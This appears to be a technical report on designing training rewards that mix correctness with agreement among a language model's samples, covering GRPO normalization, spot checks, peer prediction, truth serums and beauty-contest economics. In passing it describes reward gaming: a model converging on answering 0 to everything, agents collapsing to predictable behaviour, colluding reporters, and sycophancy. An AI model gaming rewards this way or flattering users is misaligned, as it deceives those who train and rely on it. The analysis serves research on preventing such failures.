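advantage = R(group) − [K/(K − 1)]·R(group without the answer)

For pairwise rewards, this takes a little extra arithmetic and no additional model calls. Groups of 2 need a different baseline, because the one remaining answer has no other answer to agree with.

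Correcting the estimator does not always improve accuracy, though. In the example of eleven arithmetic answers, four are the correct 12, six are 15 and one is 9. If agreement is the share of matching samples and w = 0.2, GRPO gives 12 a higher advantage than 15 (0.06 against 0.02, before dividing by the standard deviation). Team-GRPO gives 12 an advantage of −0.02 and 15 an advantage of 0.15. Team-GRPO favours the popular mistake because each additional 15 also raises the agreement scores of the other 15s.

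Team-GRPO is the right choice if the designer wants a group that agrees. If agreement is only a clue to whether an answer is correct, there is no reason to credit an answer for raising its groupmates' scores, and α = 0 is a better fit. For pairwise terms in groups of size K > 2, multiplying GRPO's coefficient by (K − 1)/(K − 2) has the effect of α = 0. The multiplier is 1.5 in groups of 4 and about 1.17 in groups of 8.

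### An agreement bonus that did nothing

Dividing by the standard deviation can remove an agreement bonus completely. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles that describe the order of several items and ask a yes-or-no question about two of them. Each training batch contained four wordings of one puzzle, with four sampled answers to each. An answer earned 1 for being correct, plus a bonus with λ = 0.5 for agreeing with the answers to the other wordings more often than chance. In this report's terms, the truth weight was 0.67.

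The bonus could change the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer by at most 0.25, so it could never reverse the gap of 1 that came from correctness. GRPO removed this effect because it formed a separate group for each wording, and within a group all right answers had the same reward, as did all wrong answers. If three of the four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73, whether the gap is 0.75, 1 or 1.25.

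To check whether the agreement bonus changed training, Jiang and Zhai computed the advantages with and without it. The cosine between the two sets was 1.0000 at every step that had any effect, so the model had in practice trained at a truth weight of 1. Even so, on twelve types of ordering it had not trained on, the share of puzzles it answered the same way under two wordings rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. Without the check, this gain could easily have been credited to the bonus.

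They then built a version in which the bonus could take effect, with all sixteen answers in one group and no division by the standard deviation. The bonus now changed the direction of most updates that had any effect, but only slightly, with a mean cosine of 0.9987, or an angle of about 3°. On puzzles where the samples disagreed, the majority answer was almost always right, so rewarding agreement pushed the model in the same direction as rewarding correctness. The bonus raised consistency by 1.8 points with one random seed and 0.2 with the other, while changing the seed alone moved it by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

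The first version had no effect because of the algorithm, and the second had none because the bonus was nearly redundant. Neither result shows that rewarding agreement would be harmless on questions where the majority is usually wrong.

### How division can inflate a tiny bonus

The opposite problem occurs when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose seven of eleven samples say 15, four say 9, and the right answer is 12. Under the majority-vote reward, each 15 earns 1 − w and each 9 earns nothing. Subtracting the mean gives each 15 an advantage of 0.18 at w = 0.5 and only 0.004 at w = 0.99. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes the advantage 0.76 at every weight below 1, so changing the truth weight within that range has no effect on this question.

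Such groups are common on hard questions. A model that is right on 10% of its attempts produces no right answer in 43% of groups of eight.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage this can do, although with a different side reward. The model controlled an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and earned 10 for completing a task plus a small bonus for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the bonus, equivalent to truth weights between about 0.99 and 0.999. In every case, the model ended up completing at most 1% of its tasks and settled into behaviour whose results it could predict almost perfectly. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of training without the bonus.

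The cancellation is exact only if nothing else varies within the failed group. A penalty for invalid actions, for example, can compete with the bonus. Wang's agents had such a penalty, set at 0.1, which was also the largest coefficient on the bonus. But runs with the penalty and no bonus never collapsed, so Wang attributes the collapse to the bonus.

The same mechanism helps explain why a weight of 0.9 on correctness failed in three of the four experiments by Li and colleagues. Before training, the smaller model solved only 14% of the test problems in four attempts, so many of its early groups probably contained no right answer. In those groups, a short or negative answer received its full advantage, no matter how small its weight was.

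Dropping the division does not fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that only subtracts the mean, on an equal sum of the two rewards. Accuracy was between 4% and 21%, about as low as with ordinary GRPO. This is unsurprising at equal weights, since a certain reward for brevity is worth more than an uncertain one for correctness.

Division doesn't necessarily change which of two answers wins. For copies with one wrong answer, it preserves the order of the rewards within each group, so the last column of the table for copies stays the same. But it changes the thresholds at lower truth weights. At w = 0.25, the share of copies that must already be right rises from 25% to 31% in groups of 4 and falls from 31% to 29% in groups of 8.

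With three or more reward levels, dividing rewards by their spread within each group can also change the direction of training. *GradAlign* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely answers worth 0, 1 and 3. The middle answer is worth less than the average of 1.33, so the exact gradient makes it less likely. With groups of 2, division keeps only which answer earned more. The middle answer is pushed up when paired with the worst answer and down equally when paired with the best, so on average its probability doesn't change.

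### What to use instead

Trainers have good reasons to divide by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets the division as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on questions where rewards vary little. But a designer may have wanted those differences in reward to stay small. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds the same conflict when a trainer deliberately gives some questions larger rewards than others. If each reward is either zero or an amount fixed for that question, division cancels the difference between questions, while subtracting only the mean preserves it.

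*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the change of objective to the division and treats subtracting the mean as harmless. This is correct for a reward based only on truth. When agreement among samples is rewarded, a trainer who drops the division still has to account for the effect of subtracting the mean.

Another option is to normalize truth and agreement separately within each group before adding them, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO. When every answer is wrong, the truth term contributes nothing and the agreement term keeps its factor of 1 − w, so a small weight on agreement has a small effect compared with the rewards on other questions. When they trained a model to use software tools, GDPO also did better than dropping the division, which led the model to learn to make correct calls but not to reliably learn the required format.

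Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that normalizing each term separately divides its weight by its standard deviation on the question. In the group of eleven arithmetic answers with four correct 12s, the standard deviation is 0.48 for truth and 0.15 for agreement measured by matching samples. Normalizing them separately therefore makes agreement count about three times as much relative to truth and raises the critical weight from 0.17 to 0.39.

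Adding rewards without first matching their scales can be just as misleading. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines an agreement reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty that has a much larger scale. When the trainer added the two with equal coefficients before normalizing, certainty influenced the update about ten times as strongly as agreement, which had almost no effect.

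Reward terms can overlap even when they are on the same scale. When the majority is usually right, truth and agreement rise together, and adding them counts their shared variation twice. With a correlation of 0.5, written weights of 1 on truth and 0.5 on agreement act like weights of about 1.10 and 0.74 on their uncorrelated parts. Whether this needs correcting depends on whether the designer meant the weights to apply to the original terms or to those uncorrelated parts. Olaleye and colleagues tried a correction that removes the overlap, but it can reverse the sign of the smaller weight. With weights of 1 and 0.5, this happens once the correlation exceeds 0.8. In a mathematics experiment with two almost identical rewards, for correctness and format, the correction lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

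A trainer can check whether an agreement term is active without relying on formulas, by comparing advantages computed with and without the term, as Jiang and Zhai did. This comparison needs no extra samples and can run at every step. Reporting it separately for groups with no right answer would also show when a tiny bonus controls the whole update.

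## Checking some answers against the truth instead of weighting all of them

A weighted sum of correctness and agreement requires the trainer to check whether every answer is right. A design that requires fewer checks rewards a fraction p of answers for correctness and the rest for agreement, so the influence of truth depends on how often the trainer checks.

### Random checks as a truth weight

If the trainer picks the checks at random and the agent can't predict them, an answer's expected reward is

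p·T + (1 − p)·C

This is the blended reward with p in place of w, so the critical weight becomes a critical check rate. With the majority-vote reward and a perfect checker, a right answer earns more on average than a popular mistake when the trainer checks more than half the answers.

A designer who can't afford that many checks can pay more for each one. If a checked answer earns a·T, the effective truth weight is

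w = p·a / (p·a + 1 − p)

Checking 5% of answers against the truth and rewarding them 19 times as much as the rest gives truth a weight of 0.5. The drawback is noise, since someone who answers only ten questions has a 60% chance of having none of them checked.

Raising the reward for checked answers doesn't work under GRPO if the trainer checks a whole question at a time. This is the natural choice because one label serves every sample. Each group then contains only truth rewards or only agreement rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 19. For the eleven arithmetic answers, with agreement measured by matching samples, the critical check rate is 0.39, the same as the critical weight when the trainer normalizes the two terms separately. To make rare checks count for more, the trainer has to multiply the advantages after the division.

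### Fixed labels and predictable checks

Whether an agent learns to answer truthfully depends on the chance of a check given everything it can see before it answers. Suppose the critical check rate is 0.5 and a trainer checks 60% of questions overall, but 90% of those in mathematics and only 30% of those in history. An agent that can tell the subjects apart faces a truth weight of 0.9 in mathematics and 0.3 in history, so it learns to give popular falsehoods about history.

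A fixed labelled set takes this to the extreme, with a truth weight of 1 on the labelled questions and 0 on the others. The earlier agent knows the answers to 100 questions, and on 40 of them a false answer is more popular. The table shows its accuracy under the majority-vote reward if it learns each question separately and the popular answers stay the same.

| Share of questions checked | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |
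|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer draws new checks each time | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Trainer keeps a fixed labelled set | 64% | 72% | 84% | 96% |

The fixed set does better with few labels because it concentrates the truth checks where they can change the outcome, but it does worse with many because answers to the unlabelled questions are never checked against the truth.

Checking a new random sample on each pass also saves less labelling than it seems to. A trainer who checks a new 10% of the questions on each of ten passes through the data needs labels for 65% of them, and has no good reason to ignore the labels from earlier passes. Random checks therefore suit people, who usually answer each question once, better than language models, whose trainers mostly use fixed labelled sets.

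### Peer prediction and its uninformative equilibria

When students grade each other's essays, reading takes effort, and the teacher can't regrade everything. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for this situation. The rules score each report by comparing it with other people's reports. They make honesty an equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, a student does best by doing the same.

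But they also have equilibria in which nobody reads the essays. Suppose half the essays are good, a careful reader judges an essay correctly 80% of the time, and the effort of reading one is equivalent to losing 0.1 points. Two careful readers agree on 68% of essays, so if a match earns 1 point, each nets an average of 0.58. If everyone writes "good" on every essay, each gets 1. A student who starts reading while the others keep writing "good" nets only 0.4, so nobody has a reason to start.

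Later rules subtract the rate at which two students' reports would match by chance, estimated from their reports on different essays. Writing "good" every time then earns nothing, while honest reports earn 0.18 before subtracting the effort of reading. But *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that students can see more than an essay's quality. Suppose half the essays are long, and everyone calls only the long ones good. Their reports always match but would match half the time by chance, so each student earns 0.5 without reading the essays.

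They prove that this problem affects every payment rule that relies only on the reports and works without knowing how people's observations are distributed. For any such rule, there is a setting in which every reporter would rather coordinate on a low-effort signal than report the one the designer wants. The rule cannot distinguish between signals with the same statistical pattern, so reporters can earn as much from a signal that takes no effort as from honest judgement. Some experiments with real people found honest reporting, but in one, participants settled on an uninformative equilibrium.

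### Why adding peer prediction can require more checks

The obvious remedy is to have teaching assistants grade a random share of the essays and pay students for matching the assistants' grades. The teacher must still decide how to pay students for grading the essays that no assistant checks. The teacher can use peer prediction or a flat payment, which is the same whatever grade the student reports.

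One might expect peer prediction to reduce the number of checks, since it uses extra information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown show that it can do the opposite. Suppose the assistants are always right, and a checked report also earns its match minus the chance rate. A careful report then earns 0.3 on a checked essay and a report based on length earns 0. With a flat payment elsewhere, reading is worthwhile when 0.3p is above 0.1, so the assistants need to check a third of the essays. In general,

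minimum p = cost of effort / (check payment for careful work − check payment for lazy work)

A student who faces this rule should read carefully whatever the other students do.

With peer prediction on the unchecked essays, the checks also have to outweigh the reward for coordinating on length. Honest reporting by everyone beats grading by length only if

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.1 > 0.5(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 0.68, twice the rate that the flat payment needs. Even then, grading by length remains an equilibrium until p reaches 0.75.

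Their theorem covers every case in which the lazy equilibrium exists and pays better than the honest one when effort is free and nothing is checked. Under mild conditions, that includes all the peer-prediction rules of this kind that they knew of. They had also tried the flat payment in a peer-grading system that worked well over three years of a large class.

A flat payment is an agreement term that never varies, so a popular mistake earns no more from it than the truth does, and the critical weight only has to offset the effort of finding the right answer. Effort doesn't reduce a language model's reward unless the reward penalizes long reasoning, so without that penalty, any positive rate of accurate checks would favour the truth. But a flat reward gives GRPO no training signal, so the model learns nothing from the unchecked questions, which were the reason for using agreement.

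### The reply from Spot Check Equivalence

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes this result to three assumptions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown add up payments task by task, but a tournament that ranks workers by total score can often motivate the same effort for less money. They hold the payment for a checked task fixed, although a designer could raise it and check less. They also assume that everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same signal.

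For the essay example, the table gives the check rate at which honest reporting becomes the better outcome for students.

| Setting | Flat payment on unchecked essays | Peer prediction on unchecked essays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone can see essay length | 33% | 68% |
| The same, with check payments doubled | 17% | 46% |
| Lazy students guess independently | 33% | 0% |

Doubling the payment lowers both checking rates, but the flat payment still needs fewer checks. Removing the shared signal reverses this. Independent guesses then match only by chance, so lazy students earn nothing and peer prediction needs no checks.

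Xu and colleagues propose measuring a peer-prediction rule by its spot check equivalence, the share of tasks a designer would have to check against the truth to motivate effort equally well. They simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 items and competed for tournament payments, with error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing dataset. When the target was 60% of full effort, paying workers when their reports matched did better than checking 60% of the tasks. Rules based on the statistical dependence between two workers' reports did slightly worse than checking half. All the rules did poorly when the target effort was low, because each worker's peers were then mostly guessing.

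These figures are impressive for payments computed without checking any answers against the truth, but the simulated workers all report honestly, and those who make no effort produce independent noise. The simulation gives them no easily judged feature, such as essay length, to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues accept that the original criticism remains strong where such features exist. In AI training, for example, they note that people who rate a chatbot's answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds far more easily than whether it is true.

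So the case for peer prediction depends on whether the reporters share a cue that lets them agree without working out the answer. Samples from one language model are likely to share one, and the model that learned to answer 0 to everything had found such a cue.

### The Peer Truth Serum

Another approach is to change the agreement term so that following the crowd stops paying. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, pay a report r only if it matches a randomly chosen peer's report, and make the payment larger for rarer answers:

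payment = c / R(r) for a match, and 0 otherwise

R(r) is the share of earlier reports that gave the same answer, and c is a constant.

Suppose 80% of a product's reviews are good and 20% are bad. A customer who has a bad experience now thinks the next customer has a 40% chance of having one too. If every match earned 1, this customer would earn more by writing "good", which matches 60% of the time. Under the serum with c = 1, "good" earns an average of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and "bad" earns 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the honest review earns more.

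The customer's bad experience only has to raise their estimate of that answer's share by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other answer. They don't have to believe that most people share the experience. The reporters also need roughly the same starting beliefs, close to the published shares. If the published shares are far off, people may misreport, but only by choosing answers they think are under-represented, which moves the published shares towards their beliefs.

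Someone who knows only the published shares expects to earn c from any answer, because R cancels each answer's chance of a match. This removes most of a popular mistake's lead. If R is the group's own vote shares for the eleven arithmetic answers, the popular 15 earns 0.92 and the right answer earns 0.83, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from matching shares alone. The critical weight falls from 0.17 to 0.08.

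The serum can't stop people from colluding. In the review example, honest customers earn 1.25 on average. If everyone agreed to write "bad", each would earn 5 until the published shares reflected those answers.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum against sycophancy

A model is sycophantic if it changes its answer to suit what the user seems to believe. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, trained against this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model writes 64 responses, and each gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The reward for a response with answer k is

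log(share of the group that answered k / predicted share for k) − prediction error

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all 64 predictions. The prediction error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's actual split and the response's own prediction. This error is zero only if the prediction is exact.

An answer therefore earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 60% of the responses side with the user, but every response predicted 70%. Siding with the user earns log(0.6/0.7) = −0.15 and disagreeing earns log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, before accounting for prediction error, which is the same for every response. The majority-vote reward would have favoured the 60%. But if every response had predicted an even split, siding with the user would earn 0.18 and disagreeing −0.22. The serum therefore discourages conformity only when the predictions are good enough.

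In their proofs, Mytsyk and colleagues treat each response as a strategic reporter with a private opinion drawn from the model's underlying belief. Under this assumption, an honest prediction maximizes the expected reward. If predictions are honest and the group is large, repeating the user's view earns less on average across questions than reporting one's own opinion, even if many of the other responses are sycophantic. No answering rule shared by the whole group earns more from the first part of the reward than honesty does.

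The proofs rank the expected rewards but do not show that GRPO reaches the honest outcome. A group in which every response states the opposite of its opinion earns the same reward as an honest group. If every response in a group agrees with the user and predicts unanimous agreement, the group earns zero reward and produces no update, so a model that reaches that state stays there.

In the main experiment, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under user pressure on 23% of test questions before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares this run with runs that used other rewards, in percentage points.

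| Training reward | Change in how often answers flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Its answer part alone | +24.5 | −29 |
| Its prediction part alone | −13.6 | +11 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15.0 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11.3 | −13 |
| Correctness alone (w = 1) | −18.0 | +17 |

The serum used no labels and nearly matched a pure truth reward. The robust version has stronger guarantees for small groups, but it rewards matching a peer and gives nothing extra for rare answers, and it failed. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy. The third row makes this less convincing, because the prediction part ignores the response's own answer and still achieved most of the effect, which they cannot explain. Each result comes from a single run on 100 test questions, so one question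 changes a score by about a point.

The effect did not carry over well to other models. On the same test, sycophancy rose slightly for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9 points for Phi-3-mini, but the researchers chose that model's checkpoint by hand after looking at accuracy. In longer conversations, however, all five models held their position for more turns, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples cut SmolLM3's flip rate to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation.

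The serum rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so it doesn't correct sincere mistakes. Adding a correctness term might fix this, but Mytsyk and colleagues tested correctness only on its own, so their experiments don't show how much weight it would need when combined with the serum.

### Training on a labelled fraction

Partial checking for language models usually combines a fixed set of labelled questions with a larger unlabelled set, where the reward is for agreement. The labels are meant to keep the model from converging on wrong answers to the unlabelled questions. Yang and colleagues' TRAPO experiments suggest that labels alone don't prevent this. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks.

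| Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Treatment of unlabelled questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | Majority vote | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Majority vote | 39.2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | TRAPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TRAPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | | 45.5% |

Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions, scored by majority vote, to 1,000 labelled ones made no useful difference. Adding unlabelled questions lowered scores when the labelled questions were about mathematics and the unlabelled ones weren't. Training on 1,000 labelled mathematics questions alone gave an average of 52.1% on three tests outside mathematics, and adding 1,000 non-mathematical questions with majority voting reduced it to 45.8%. The change of subject was an obvious cue to which questions had labels, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model used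 it.

TRAPO still uses majority votes, but only on questions where they seem trustworthy. It trains on the labelled questions alone for eight passes, while recording how often the model's answers to each unlabelled question match the majority. It then compares each question's history with the average history of success on labelled questions, and adds the most similar tenth of the unlabelled questions to training, plus any others above a similarity threshold. The rest do not affect training, which is equivalent to giving every answer to them the same reward.

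With 4,000 labels, TRAPO matched a model trained with all 45,000. The model with all the labels still scored higher on AIME 2024 (25.1% against 24.3%) and AMC (62.0% against 60.0%), although the abstract reports that TRAPO won on every benchmark. Yang and colleagues also note that more passes over a small dataset can beat fewer passes over a large one, so the labels may not explain the whole result.

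*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to check a claim against a document by asking itself a series of questions, answering them, and then declaring the claim supported or refuted. The paper varies the supervision rate s, which is the fraction of training claims that have labels. Each claim stays labelled or unlabelled throughout training. Four of the seven rewards never need a label. For unlabelled claims, the trainer changes the other three: it drops the reward for a correct verdict, replaces the second with a reward for agreeing with the group's majority verdict, and bases the third on whether removing an answer changes the verdict.

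With every claim labelled, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 86.3% on nine familiar benchmarks and 69.8% on two unfamiliar ones. With 10% labelled, it scored 84.6% and 69.7%. The untrained model already scored 83.7% on the familiar benchmarks, so labelling 10% of the claims achieved only about a third of the gain from labelling them all. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the untrained model scored 68.5% with its best prompt, and labelling 10% achieved nearly all of the small gain.

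The method also uses more true labels than the 10% rate suggests. Before hiding 90% of the labels, Roy Dipta and colleagues used all of them to remove claims that were too easy or probably mislabelled, and to balance the two verdicts. They also tried no rate below 10%, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the remaining labels from the effect of the four rewards that need no labels.

### Choosing which questions to label

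Yang and colleagues chose their labelled questions at random and left open which ones would guide training best. The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests a partial answer. The model learns nothing from a label when all the samples agree, because their rewards are then equal. A label helps most when a minority of the samples are right and the majority share a wrong answer. If seven of eight samples share a mistake, majority voting gives the one right answer an advantage of −2.65, and a label changes this to +2.65.

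Questions on which the samples disagree are also more likely to have a wrong majority, at least for models whose agreement is informative. Suppose the samples mostly agree on 60 questions, where the majority is right 95% of the time, and are split on another 40, where it is right 55% of the time. Twenty labels would correct about nine wrong majorities if the trainer used them on split questions, about four if it chose questions at random, and about one if it used them on questions with high agreement.

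But if only disagreement triggers a check, a model can avoid checks by agreeing with itself, for example by always answering 0. Labelling a few unanimous questions at random would at least reveal the false consensus. With human reporters, it may even be better to prioritize checking answers that agree. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest letting the chance of a check depend on the reports themselves, to catch groups that have stopped doing the work. Graders who agree on every essay would be natural candidates for a check.

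## Equilibrium when each agent anticipates the others

Students who grade essays by length are using a cue everyone can see to predict what other students will report. In Morris and Shin's model, the shared cue also carries information about the truth, so even someone with no wish to conform would give it some weight, and people who want to conform give it more. Economists call this kind of model a beauty contest, after Keynes's comparison of investors to people guessing which face others will find prettiest.

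### The best response

Each person in a large population chooses a number, such as a price, and wants it to be close to an unknown true value. Everyone sees a public signal, such as a central bank's forecast, and each person also sees a private signal. Every signal equals the true value plus an independent random error. A signal's precision is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision a, and each private signal has precision b.

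A person's loss is

w · (distance from the truth)² + (1 − w) · (average squared distance from other people's choices)

Morris and Shin subtract the population's average of the second part, but one person among very many can't change that average, so it doesn't affect anyone's decision. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives the best response:

choice = w · (expected truth) + (1 − w) · (expected average choice)

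Suppose both signals have a precision of 1, w is 0.5, and an investor sees a public signal of 10 and a private signal of 20. The investor's best estimate of the truth is 15. Other people's private signals average out to the truth, so the investor expects them to average 15. If each person chose their own best estimate, halfway between their private signal and the public signal of 10, the investor would expect an average choice of 12.5. The investor's best response would then be halfway between 15 and 12.5, or 13.75.

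But the others are making the same adjustment, so their average should be closer to 10 than that. Allowing for this lowers the investor's choice to 13.44, another round lowers it to 13.36, and the sequence settles at 13.33. This is the Nash equilibrium, and the public signal has a weight of two-thirds in it instead of one-half. In general,

weight on the public signal = a / (a + w·b)

To derive this, suppose everyone else gives the public signal a weight of k. The best response is to give it a weight of a/(a + b) + (1 − w)·k·b/(a + b), and in equilibrium this weight equals k. People therefore act as if their private signals had precision w·b instead of b.

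Morris and Shin explain the extra weight through beliefs about other people's beliefs. The investor expects the truth to be 15 and the average estimate of it to be 12.5. One layer further up, the investor expects others to predict an average estimate of 11.25. Each layer halves the influence of the private signal, so the sequence approaches the public value of 10. The higher layers matter more when truth has less weight.

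### The frontier

If everyone gives the public signal a weight of k, the two averages are

- mean squared error: k²/a + (1 − k)²/b
- mean squared disagreement between two people: 2(1 − k)²/b

The table gives the equilibrium when both precisions are 1.

| Truth weight w | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the public signal | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1 |
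| Mean squared disagreement | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0 |

When error is plotted against disagreement (D), these points lie on the curve error = 1 + D − √(2D). Lower values of both are better. The curve is flat at the accurate end, where D is 0.5, and gets steeper as disagreement shrinks. Lowering w from 1 to 0.8 removes about a fifth of the disagreement and raises the error by only 1%. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0 removes the last 0.06 of disagreement and raises the error by 0.28. A designer who values agreement for its own sake can therefore get a good deal of it with little added error, but complete agreement adds much more.

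Accuracy never drops suddenly, unlike in the earlier example of copies choosing between two answers. People here can move a little way towards the public signal, and the equilibrium is unique at every w above 0, so it doesn't matter where they start. (At exactly 0, any shared rule is an equilibrium, including adding 5 to the public signal. The last column shows the limit as w approaches 0.)

The total loss of accuracy depends on how precise the public signal is. If everyone agrees on the public signal and ignores their private ones, the error is 1/a, where a is the public signal's precision. The minimum error is 1/(a + b), where b is the precision of a private signal, and people reach it by weighting both signals by their precision. With b = 1, complete agreement raises the error only from 0.20 to 0.25 when the public signal is four times as precise as a private one, but from 0.8 to 4 when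 it is a quarter as precise.

### What a planner would choose

A planner who could tell everyone how to use their signals and wanted to minimize the population's average loss would weight the signals differently than agents do in equilibrium. At w = 0.5, with both precisions at 1, the planner would give the public signal a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.67. Error would rise from 0.56 to 0.63, but disagreement would fall from 0.22 to 0.13, lowering the average loss from 0.389 to 0.375.

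People don't reach this outcome by themselves because they ignore their effect on others. Someone who moves towards the public signal gets closer to other people, which benefits those people too. If everyone else used the planner's weight of 0.75, a single person would do better with 0.69.

The equilibrium and the planner's choice are different points on the frontier, so at either one, accuracy can't improve without reducing agreement, or agreement without reducing accuracy. For any w, the planner's choice is the equilibrium that people would reach at a truth weight of w/(2 − w). Exact-gradient training gave the copies the same effective truth weight, for the same reason.

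Whether people conform too little or too much depends on how the planner counts agreement. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) gives a general account based on two kinds of error, volatility and dispersion. Volatility arises when noise in the public signal moves the whole group away from the truth. Dispersion arises when noise in the private signals spreads people around the group's average. More weight on the public signal increases volatility and reduces dispersion.

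Let v be the social loss from a unit of volatility divided by the loss from a unit of dispersion. The planner's weight on the public signal is a/(a + v·b), which is the equilibrium formula with v in place of w. Angeletos and Pavan call 1 − v the socially optimal degree of coordination and compare it with the degree that people choose for themselves, which is 1 − w here. The table compares three ways of counting agreement at w = 0.5. In all three, individuals give the public signal the same equilibrium weight of 0.67.

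| What the agreement part of the loss measures | v | Planner's weight on the public signal | People conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from each other person | 1/3 | 0.75 | Too little |
| Distance from the group's average | 1/2 | 0.67 | The right amount |
| Distance from others, relative to the population's average | 1 | 0.50 | Too much |

In the second row, a person who moves also shifts the group's average slightly. This helps people on one side of the average as much in total as it hurts those on the other, so the person isn't ignoring any net effect on others. The third row is Morris and Shin's own version, in which the planner cares only about accuracy.

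The same behaviour can therefore be too conformist or not conformist enough, and we can't tell which just by observing it. In other examples from Angeletos and Pavan, firms coordinate too little. This happens when they invest in a new sector whose returns rise with total investment, and in some models of price setting where differences between firms' prices harm everyone.

Angeletos and Pavan show that a suitable tax or subsidy can lead individuals to the planner's choice. The designer of a blended reward can simply adjust w instead. Setting w to 1/3 produces the first row's 0.75 when agents respond only to their own rewards.

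### When better public information makes people less accurate

If people give the public signal too much weight, they also give too much weight to its errors. Morris and Shin show that making the signal more precise can then make people less accurate on average. The table gives an example with w = 0.25 and private signals with a precision of 1.

| Precision of the public signal | No signal | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
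|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weight in equilibrium | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Mean squared error in equilibrium | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Lowest possible error | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For the best accuracy, people should give a public signal with a precision of 0.125 a weight of one-ninth, but they give it one-third and would be more accurate without it. More precise private signals, by contrast, always reduce the error in this model. Morris and Shin thought the result for public signals was relevant to central banks and statistical agencies. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly ones was making financial markets too volatile.

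Svensson (2006) objected in a comment subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. Extra precision increases the error only if

a < w(1 − 2w)·b

This requires w to be below one half. The right-hand side is largest at w = 0.25, where it equals b/8, so the public signal has to be less than an eighth as precise as one person's private signal. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data and analysis than any private forecaster, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones. He also found that having a public signal reduces the error, compared with having none, whenever a is above (1 − 2w)·b. This is always true if the public signal is at least as precise as a private one.

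Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions in a reply. They pointed out that the bar for disclosure is still high when w is close to 0, since the public signal then has to be nearly as precise as a private one. Their main argument was that errors may not be independent, for instance when conventional wisdom is mistaken.

Their example has two people and w = 0.5. The two people's private signals share part of their error. The central bank has two sources, one with the same shared error and one independent of it. If the sources are equally precise, their average is twice as precise as the independent source alone. Yet publishing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for publishing only the independent source, because the average contains the error that people already share. Publishing nothing gives 0.50, so the example supports publishing selectively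 rather than withholding everything. The result also depends on the relative precision of the bank's sources. In the case Svensson considers more sensible, the source with the shared error is four times as precise as the independent one, and publishing the best combination of the two reduces the error to 0.20.

Svensson's objection is convincing for the original model, where harm occurs only when agents strongly wish to conform and the public signal is very poor. The reply identifies a more realistic danger, since shared errors are common and a signal that contains them can still look precise.

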